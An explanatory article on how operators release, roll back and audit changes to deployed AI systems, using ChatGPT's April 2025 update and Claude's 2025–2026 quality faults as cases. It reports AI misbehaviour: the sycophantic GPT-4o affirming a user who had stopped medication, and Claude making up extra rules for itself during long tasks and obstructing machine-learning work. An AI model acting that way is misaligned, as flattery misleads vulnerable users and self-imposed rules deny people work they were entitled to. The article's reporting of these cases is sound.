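# Limited release, rollback and audit records for AI systems in live use

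## What can change in an AI system that is already in use?

Operators of AI systems control changes to systems in use mainly through limited release, rollback and audit records. An operator is the company or body that runs the system for its users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. In a limited release, the operator shows a change to some users before the others. A rollback returns users to what they had before, and audit records let someone work out afterwards what changed and what the system did. Engineers developed these practices for websites and online services, and they carry over only partly to AI, largely because a single chatbot answer depends on many separate parts, any of which the operator can change overnight.

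### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Software called a router first picks which model will answer. The choice may depend on the user's subscription or on how much they have already asked that day. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans normally get GPT-6 Sol, and are switched to GPT-6 Luna once they have used up their message allowance. The same person could therefore ask about ibuprofen in the morning and again in the evening and get answers from two different models. OpenAI could change the rule for switching between them without changing either model.

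The operator's software then puts text in front of the question. Part of this text is the system prompt, which gives the operator's instructions on matters such as tone, length and forbidden subjects, and is included with every request. Small edits to it can affect the quality of answers. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instructed its programming assistant Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later found a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Under a similar limit, the ibuprofen answer could easily omit the sentence about kidney damage.

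Memory adds text from earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, facts saved from previous conversations, such as the name of the tablets. The model itself retains nothing between requests, so anything this step leaves out does not affect the answer. Claude Code also had a fault at this step. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which Anthropic said made the assistant seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

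The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, then turn the assembled text into predictions. Most people think of new weights when they hear of a new version. The weights produce a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. The operator can therefore change the mix of answers by adjusting the temperature, without changing the weights.

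Another such setting controls how long a model reasons before it replies. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from "high" to "medium" on 4 March 2026 to cut waiting times, after internal tests suggested only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users complained that the assistant felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

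While answering, the model may call a tool, such as a search engine or a database of drug interactions, and the software feeds the result back into the text. Another company may run the tool and change it on its own schedule. Safety classifiers are separate programs that check the question, the answer or both, and can block a reply or substitute another. A stricter threshold might replace the ibuprofen answer with just a referral to a pharmacist. Classifiers and model weights can change independently. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, it kept the same safeguards, according to Infobae.

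The served configuration is the exact combination of weights, system prompt, sampling settings, safety classifiers, tools, memory and routing that produced a response. Seven parts with just two versions each allow 2⁷ = 128 configurations, so a product name does little to identify which one was used. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a configuration for AI software in general as a tuple *c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*), made up of program code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions by which software transforms that data, the weights, the prompt, and the environment in which everything runs. Behaviour is a function *B*(*c*) of the whole tuple, so anyone who wants to reproduce a system's past behaviour has to pin down all six elements. Alenezi also notes that a system can get worse with every element of *c* held fixed, because the world drifts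 away from the data the model learned from. For example, a model's answers about a drug can become outdated when a new warning is issued after training.

Changes to different parts of a system can also overlap. In Claude Code, the lower reasoning setting and the memory bug were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April. Anthropic had fixed both by the time it introduced the word limits on 16 April. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

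It is even harder for users to tell what has changed. Late in 2026 OpenAI began to merge two modes of ChatGPT, Chat and Work, starting with a small group of Pro subscribers. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* compared the modes by typing "How are you?" into each. Work gave a polite reply, and Chat gave a chattier one with an emoji. The difference could come from the prompt, the weights or the routing, and the two replies alone are not enough to tell which.

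### Installing a version and exposing people to it

A team can install a new version on its servers before letting people use it, though many teams do both at once. James Shore's *Feature Flags*, a guide for programmers, describes how a team can install software whenever it likes and release it when it chooses. The photo-sharing site Flickr worked this way early on. Flickr's *Flipping Out* describes launches in which an engineer changed a single "false" to "true" to switch on code that had been on the servers for months. When Flickr redesigned its homepage, the new page made roughly ten times as many database calls as the old one. According to Kitchen Soap's *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), launch day was boring because the engineers had already run the new code, hidden from users, for ten days. They could not do the same with a feature for tagging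 people in photos because it depended on data that Flickr did not yet have.

In *Canary Release* (2014), a careful release begins with installing the new version on machines that serve no users. Engineers can test a chatbot's new weights in the same way with their own questions, and a bad answer harms nobody until the router sends users to those machines. The installation date therefore reveals little about who used a version, or when.

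In a *shadow run*, a new version of the system processes copies of real requests, but users never see its answers. The operator can compare old and new answers, or check whether the servers can handle the load, before anyone relies on the new version. Facebook (2008) used an early form, the "dark launch", for a chat service that had to go from zero to 70 million users almost overnight. Its web pages contacted the chat servers and simulated messages without showing anything on the screen. The term has since changed meaning, as *Dark Launching* (2020) warns, and some engineers now use it for partial releases that users do see.

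In a *canary release*, the new version answers a small share of real traffic while the old one answers the rest. The operator compares the two groups and then widens the release or stops it. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that the birds breathe faster than people and succumb to gas sooner.

A *feature flag* is a setting that decides which version or function a user gets, and it can be changed without reinstalling software. It can be on for one cohort, meaning the group of users assigned to one version during a limited release, and off for everyone else. Flickr's one-word switch is an example. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) lists other names for feature flags, including toggles, bits and flippers.

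A *rollback* returns traffic to an earlier served configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an older version of GPT-4o after complaints that the newer one was too flattering (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). On ordinary websites, a rollback often means rerouting users to the old version, which works only if that version is still available.

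A *kill switch* immediately stops a function, an agent (an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf) or a whole model instead of replacing it. It is suitable when no earlier version is safer. Hodgson describes the simpler original, which website operators use to turn off nonessential features, such as a panel of recommendations, under heavy load.

An *audit record* is an account, kept for later examination, of who changed what, or of what the system received, did and returned. Much of its value depends on whether people outside the responsible team can use it. Audit records grew out of the change histories that programmers keep for code. Alenezi describes a fuller form that links a single prediction to the exact code, data and processing run that produced it.

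### Why a bad answer sets off no alarm

Most of these controls are useless until somebody notices a problem. Problems are fairly easy to notice in an ordinary web service. For its example service, Google recommends monitoring response times and the standard codes with which a server reports success or failure. But a chatbot returns the same code, 200 ("OK"), whether it wrongly tells the ibuprofen user not to worry or gives the right warning. LeadDev points out that alarms designed for refusals and crashes don't go off at any point during the incident, because the failure is a fluent reply with the wrong content.

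Reproducing the fault is harder too. If a version gives a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts, an engineer who repeats the question ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Turning the randomness down to its minimum only partly helps. Small differences in arithmetic on shared servers can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the engineer would be testing a configuration that users never had.

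Brendan Burns is a Microsoft vice president and a co-founder of Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. In a March 2025 conference talk, *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, Burns (2025) argued that releases of AI models and prompts rarely give a clear signal of "working" or "broken". Any change may make some responses better and others worse, so engineers have to judge its overall effect across many different inputs.

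Burns's evidence came from Azure Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's cloud service. In remarks reported in TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025), he said the team still measured successful responses and delays, but those figures no longer showed that the system worked. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a better, though still unclear, indicator, because an outage anywhere in Azure lowered them when people were "a little bit grumpy". Burns also said that the prompt "is the code", and that his field still lacked a good way to keep versions of it separately from the surrounding program.

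The team had language models write tens of thousands of test cases and grade the results, so that it could judge changes in bulk. A member of the audience asked what would stop a model from passing bad answers or writing only tests it could solve. Burns replied that models have no motivation to write tests they know are bad. Niall Murphy, who co-wrote Google's book on keeping large services reliable, disputed this. Burns's reply seems to miss the concern, since a grader can overlook the same errors as the model it grades without any motive to do so. Both men wanted gradual release and human evaluation at some point in the process.

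OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna is an example of a mixed change. It was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering. In OpenAI's health tests, the average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. But the rate of factual errors rose on all six of the company's measures, and the score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The error rates were still lower than those of August's model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Whether the new version is worse depends on which model it is compared with and how much flattery one would accept to avoid a mistake. OpenAI's note included no comparative results on flattery, so the losses are easier to see in the published figures than the main gain, as Infobae's account shows.

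### What engineers knew before ChatGPT

Engineers had run into much of this with older kinds of machine learning. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in the 2021–2022 academic year, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more. Their products included self-driving cars, advertising, banking and chatbots. The paper's title adapts a remark by an engineer at a large cloud-computing company.

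Engineers read the figures themselves and approved each step of evaluation and release by hand, although the researchers had expected the process to be mostly automatic. Ten of the 18 engineers worked in organisations that released changes to successively larger groups of users and evaluated again at each stage.

Tests before release missed problems for ordinary reasons. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for feedback on how models had performed on live data. A manager in the self-driving industry recalled training code in which two variables had been swapped. Accuracy in training looked high, and the error was found only because a colleague happened to read the code. When something went wrong, retraining usually took too long, so engineers added rules. One team's customer-service chatbot was prone to inventing opening hours, so the team suppressed any suggested reply that contained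 a time. Such filters accumulated, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Five of the engineers kept older or simpler models ready as a fallback.

Shankar and colleagues concluded that keeping matched versions of data, code, models, filters and rules was extremely hard and vital to success. This is the same problem as keeping track of the served configuration. Their sample was small and began with the researchers' own contacts, and the engineers were describing their own work, so the study is better evidence that these practices existed than that they worked. It may also understate the present difficulty. In many of those older applications, engineers eventually learned the right answer, such as whether a customer clicked on an advertisement, but the chatbot's operator doesn't later receive a correct answer to the ibuprofen question.

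An operator that cannot know beforehand how a change will behave must release it to a few people first, so that a bad version reaches only them. It must also be able to reverse the change quickly, as measured from the first bad answer, which may come weeks before engineers agree that there is a problem. Finally, it must keep records that others can check, because it chose the change and is often the only party able to see which part of the system changed.

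## How have bad changes reached users, and how long did they last?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published three detailed accounts of changes that made their products worse, one about ChatGPT in April 2025 and two about Claude, in September 2025 and April 2026. The accounts cover seven changes, none of which the companies' tests stopped. The changes lasted between four days and about six weeks.

### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

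OpenAI trained its GPT-4o update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rating combines several scores, such as those for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

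Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a click score of 0.5, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. If the main score counts for 90% of the rating, the honest answer gets the higher rating, 0.77 to 0.63, but if the two scores count equally, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65.

The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also runs "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour, and some of these testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave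 the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had A/B tested a handful of candidate versions, and the winner was one that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top praise, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. If the employees are right, OpenAI staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch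 but had no measurement of it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the ChatGPT replies they posted. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

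By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night its engineers edited the system prompt, which they could do quickly. The edit reduced the flattery but didn't remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. On Monday 28 April the engineers began moving traffic back to an older version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

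HH therefore lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had been sycophantic for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

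GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. In early live tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users, and 75% less often with paying users. GPT-4o therefore still had the milder form of the fault when it was replaced, more than four months after GG's release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot be attributed to HH, which was live for only a few days.

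### Three faults in the machinery behind Claude

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced Claude's faults of August and September 2025 to the software that passes requests to the model and picks words from its output, not to training. Complaints had begun in early August. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon (Bedrock) and Google (Vertex AI).

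The longest-lasting fault was in routing. On 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, reading a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

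Even an error that affects 0.8% of requests can reach many people. If the errors fell at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too, so a minority of users got persistently worse responses. Anthropic estimated that about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

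A second fault corrupted the text. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer could have a Thai greeting in the middle, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice that Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours, until the early hours of 28 August, after which Anthropic rolled back the change for that model. The dates match the corruption fault's, so the notice and the postmortem probably describe the same event. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September, five days after Opus 4.1 recovered.

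The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, and it traced back to a repair made in December 2024. Claude is too large for one chip, so its software has to compare token probabilities across many chips to find the most likely tokens. Engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished. This happened because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.2500 and 0.2505 round to the same value in the 16-bit format, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers' December repair was a workaround for this.

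On 26 August 2025 Anthropic installed code that handled the rounding properly, and removed the workaround because it seemed redundant. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only when the chip was handling certain numbers of requests together. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there anyway.

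### Why canary groups did not catch them

Anthropic did test these changes. Its normal process included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a canary release to a small group. Anthropic gave several reasons why these checks missed the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result can miss a fault that users see along the way. The evaluations were also noisy, so scores moved even when quality had not changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback.

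The postmortem does not cover the canary groups specifically, but they were probably little help partly because so few requests were misrouted. Suppose misrouting made an answer ten percentage points more likely to be bad. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of bad answers would rise by only 0.08 points, too little to detect in noisy scores from a small group. A canary release also compares an old version with a new one. The change that did most of the damage, on 29 August, moved traffic between existing servers, and few engineers would have thought of it as a new version of Claude. When complaints jumped that day, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

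The variety of symptoms also made the problem harder to recognize. One user saw Thai characters and another saw careless code, while a third, on Amazon's platform, saw nothing unusual. Together the reports looked like the usual complaints about quality that AI companies receive. Willison remarks that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so an engineer could reasonably have dismissed the first ones in early August.

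### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The three Claude Code changes of March and April 2026 affected the product around the model, but not the model's weights or Anthropic's service for outside developers. The first change lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a message in the product told users about the new default. When users complained, Anthropic added notices and a more visible switch for choosing the higher setting. Most users still stayed on medium, and Anthropic dropped the new default after more complaints.

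The memory bug came from a change meant to save users money and time. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text so that they do not have to reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. After a long pause the cached copy is gone, and the next message requires processing the conversation from the start. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour away could use up a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

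Engineers deleted old reasoning to make that first message cheaper. But the deletion then repeated at every turn, sometimes in the middle of a task, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints, seemingly unrelated, about allowances running out too fast.

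The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

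Engineers discovered the effect of the 16 April word limits while investigating the other complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests after each removal, a method known as ablation. One of those tests showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Users had also been collecting evidence. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but it is consistent with the symptoms she described. She could do this analysis only because she had detailed session files, whereas someone chatting with Claude in a browser would have had little more than an impression.

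InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that the brevity instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. The evidence is weak. The user quoted the words "short and concise", but Anthropic's instruction set limits of 25 and 100 words, so the user may have found a different line about brevity. The user also judged that their workaround improved the answers. Few customers could have checked whether the instruction was still there.

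### Time to notice and time to undo

The table gives the dates in the companies' accounts. "First mitigation" means the first step that helped at least some users.

| Change | Start | First reports | First mitigation | Full reversal | Days from start to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Right after release | 27 April (system prompt) | About 29 April | 5 |
| Misrouting of Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 4 September | 16 September; Amazon 18 September | 42 to 44 |
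| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | Not dated separately | 28 August (Opus models) | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 26 August 2025 | Not dated separately | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) | 12 September (Opus 3); Sonnet 4 undated | At least 17 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Notices and switch, undated | 7 April | 34 |
| Memory bug | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | 10 April | 10 April | 15 |
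| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | 20 April | 20 April | 4 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Anthropic's postmortem dates the compiler fault to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. A 9 September notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of public status notices, described the misrouting as resolved and gave 4 September as its last day. But according to the postmortem, the fix was still rolling out to Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. Most users were probably back to normal by 4 September, which would make the episode 30 days long instead of 42.

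Noticing a bad change and undoing it take time for different reasons. OpenAI took about three days to decide that the GPT-4o update was bad and about two more to remove it. Anthropic began investigating the 2025 complaints in late August, roughly three weeks after the misrouting began. Finding and fixing the routing error took about another week, and installing the fix everywhere took up to two weeks after that. Finding the cause of the memory bug may have taken over half of the 15 days.

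Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed in the reasoning setting, and changing a default back is easy. It spent the 34 days deciding whether the users who complained were right, so faster rollback tools would not have shortened the delay. The word limits lasted only four days, partly by luck, because engineers were already examining the system prompt piece by piece after the earlier complaints. Without those complaints, a 3% drop on one test might have stayed in the product for a long time.

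Late detection also does more harm if the fault spreads. For its first 24 days, the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which adds up to about 19% of one day's traffic. If we assume the share averaged 5% over the six days from 29 August to 4 September (Anthropic published only the peak), those six days would total 30% of a day's traffic, more than the previous 24 days combined.

### Faults that nobody wrote up

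These seven changes are a poor sample because the companies chose which failures to describe, and they described these after loud public complaints. Companies would usually publish no postmortem for a bad version that engineers caught in a canary release at 1% of traffic, and they can't publish one for a fault that nobody has found. Outsiders also can't calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how many changes went well. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At least one was bad, or two if Altman's remark about GG is fair, but five updates are far too few to estimate a rate from.

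A fault in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, shows what the sample can miss. OpenAI's Codex team investigated after users complained in the autumn of 2025. On 31 October, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no conclusive large problem, only some smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour. According to a user, johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the team had missed a fault caused by a security change that shipped on 1 October. The user reported the fault on 8 January 2026 with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements, and a fix followed on 9 January.

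On that timeline, the fault took 99 days to notice and one day to repair. This is the user's own account, and it does not establish that the fault caused the October complaints. But it suggests that the durations the companies gave may be too short. If the user had not looked for the fault, it would have no end date and would not be in any table.

Companies also decide how much to disclose about the faults they admit. In November 2026 Anthropic fixed errors that had charged Claude subscribers for more usage than they had consumed, and it offered all subscribers on four paid plans a free usage reset. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the errors had lasted or how many accounts they had affected. Outsiders cannot work out the duration from the reset.

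Later that month, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that he attributed part of the problem to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. For now, it advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. Arbus gave no date for a fix. Since the behaviour appears in more than one model, it is unclear which earlier version a rollback would restore.

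### What the companies promised to change

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), as a possible reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing by staff. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase, and to list known weaknesses in release notes. In July 2025, four former US government technology officials objected in the Georgetown brief that outsiders had no way to check any of this. OpenAI had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

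The GPT-5 system card provided some evidence eight days later. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the better result may partly reflect training on something similar to the test. Sycophancy also fell by 69% to 75% in live traffic, which is more convincing evidence, although OpenAI made the measurement itself and called it preliminary.

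OpenAI had also admitted in May that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares a new version of ChatGPT's default model with the August version on tests that include emotional reliance. The alpha phase is harder to trace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. These partners were outsiders testing the model early, but they are a more selective group than volunteers from among ChatGPT's ordinary users.

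The promise to block launches is the most important one and the hardest to check from outside. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, it published the higher error rates, consistent with its promise about release notes, but it launched the update even though errors had risen on all six measures. A decline alone is evidently not enough to block a launch. The commercial pressure behind the 2025 mistake also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the figures that had favoured HH.

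In September 2025, Anthropic promised to improve detection with more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live system, and tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. It had already added a test for stray foreign characters. Half a year later, it again reported that complaints had been hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback" and that its evaluations had not reproduced the problem at first. This does not prove that Anthropic broke its promises, because the 2026 faults were inside Claude Code, and tests of the underlying servers could have worked properly without detecting them. But the new tests evidently did not cover the whole product.

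In April 2026 Anthropic made more specific commitments. It said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It would release any change that might make Claude less capable gradually, with soak periods, which are fixed waits at one level of exposure before the next increase. Anthropic also reported that it had built tools for reviewing prompt changes and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Only Anthropic can see whether a soak period has ever stopped a bad change.

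The commitment to explain product decisions was tested early, in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits on research into language models, which could change an answer without the user knowing. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that outside researchers discovered the limits and that Anthropic apologised. Infobae reports that Anthropic withdrew the hidden version after two days. The company kept the restriction but promised to disclose when it applied, by showing users that a weaker model was answering or by giving developers a reason for the refusal.

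## How can a new version be limited to some users?

Anthropic promised in April 2026 to release risky changes gradually but did not say who should get them first. Operators can choose these users in two ways. They can divide the traffic, usually at random, so that a small cohort uses the new version first. Or they can set up access tiers, which are levels of capability open only to users who meet a stated condition, such as a verified identity or profession. Dividing traffic mainly protects people against faults the operator doesn't know about, while tiers are for known dangers, such as a model that is good at breaking into computers.

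### From a shadow run to everyone

A cautious release often starts with a shadow run, because users don't see the new version's answers and so can't be misled by them. But shadow runs work less well for conversations than for web pages. If the old version asks the ibuprofen user about kidney disease, the user's next message will answer that question, even though the new version might never have asked it. The operator is therefore testing the new version's replies one at a time, in conversations that the old version has steered. The operator also has to disconnect any tool that changes something, because otherwise a shop's assistant and its shadow copy would both pay each refund.

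Staff usually get the new version next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use inside the company before more employees could use the Astra model as a coding agent. Astra models first had to pass alignment tests, which check roughly whether a model keeps to what its operators and users intend, and a monitoring system could alert people who could stop a job. Staff are a convenient early group, but they work on the product and know how it usually behaves. Anthropic's employees at first could not reproduce the faults that Claude Code's customers complained about. Outside volunteers are more varied and expect some faults, but they are often enthusiasts who will rephrase a question after a bad answer that other people would believe.

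In the canary release that follows, the operator raises the new version's share of traffic in steps, with a soak period at each one. Suppose the share is 1% for two days, 5% for two more and 25% for three, before the version goes to everyone. If engineers find and fix a fault at the end of the third day, the faulty version has handled the equivalent of 7% of one day's traffic (two days at 1% and one at 5%). Releasing to everyone at once would have exposed three full days' traffic, about 43 times as much.

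This calculation overstates the benefit of a gradual release, because it assumes that engineers notice the fault equally fast in both cases. With 5% of the users, complaints arrive at a twentieth of the rate. If one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint and engineers act after 500 complaints, about 500,000 people will have had a bad answer by then, whatever the percentage. The small stage only spreads those answers over a longer time. It still reduces the number of bad answers during the days that engineers spend finding the cause and reversing the change, and it helps much more if they compare the two groups directly instead of waiting for complaints.

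The length of the soak period also limits which faults can appear. Claude Code's memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute stage could not have revealed it, whatever percentage of users had the new version. A fault that depends on weekend use or month-end accounts needs an even longer soak period.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* that fixed test cases and live traffic catch different faults, because a change can do well on familiar cases and fail on the odd documents that real customers send. They work for FlowX.AI, a company whose software runs AI agents for businesses. In their design, a change must first beat the existing version on a fixed set of test cases. It then gets a share of live traffic, for instance 10%, and the software automatically restores the old version if the measurements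 get worse. Their worked example, an insurer's claims system, uses invented figures, so it is not evidence that the method works.

### Sorting users into 100 buckets

To put 5% of users on a new version, most operators sort users into buckets by arithmetic rather than keeping a list of names. The software joins the user's identifier to the name of the release and feeds the result to a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after dividing that number by 100 is the user's bucket, from 0 to 99.

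Suppose user 48213 and a release named "brief-answers" produce the number 2,917,346,058. Dividing it by 100 leaves a remainder of 58, so this user is in bucket 58. At 5%, buckets 0 to 4 get the new version, and at 25%, buckets 0 to 24 get it. User 48213 keeps the old version until the share reaches 59%. Every server can do this calculation itself and get the same result, and users who have the new version keep it as the share grows.

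The name of the release matters because it reshuffles users among the buckets for each release. Without it, the same people, those in buckets 0 to 4, would be the first to try every change. Reshuffling also means that two separate 5% releases share only about 0.25% of all users (0.05 × 0.05), which makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

A hundred buckets may be too few for a large service. For ChatGPT in April 2025, the smallest group that could get a new version would have been about 5 million weekly users, compared with about 50,000 if there were 10,000 buckets.

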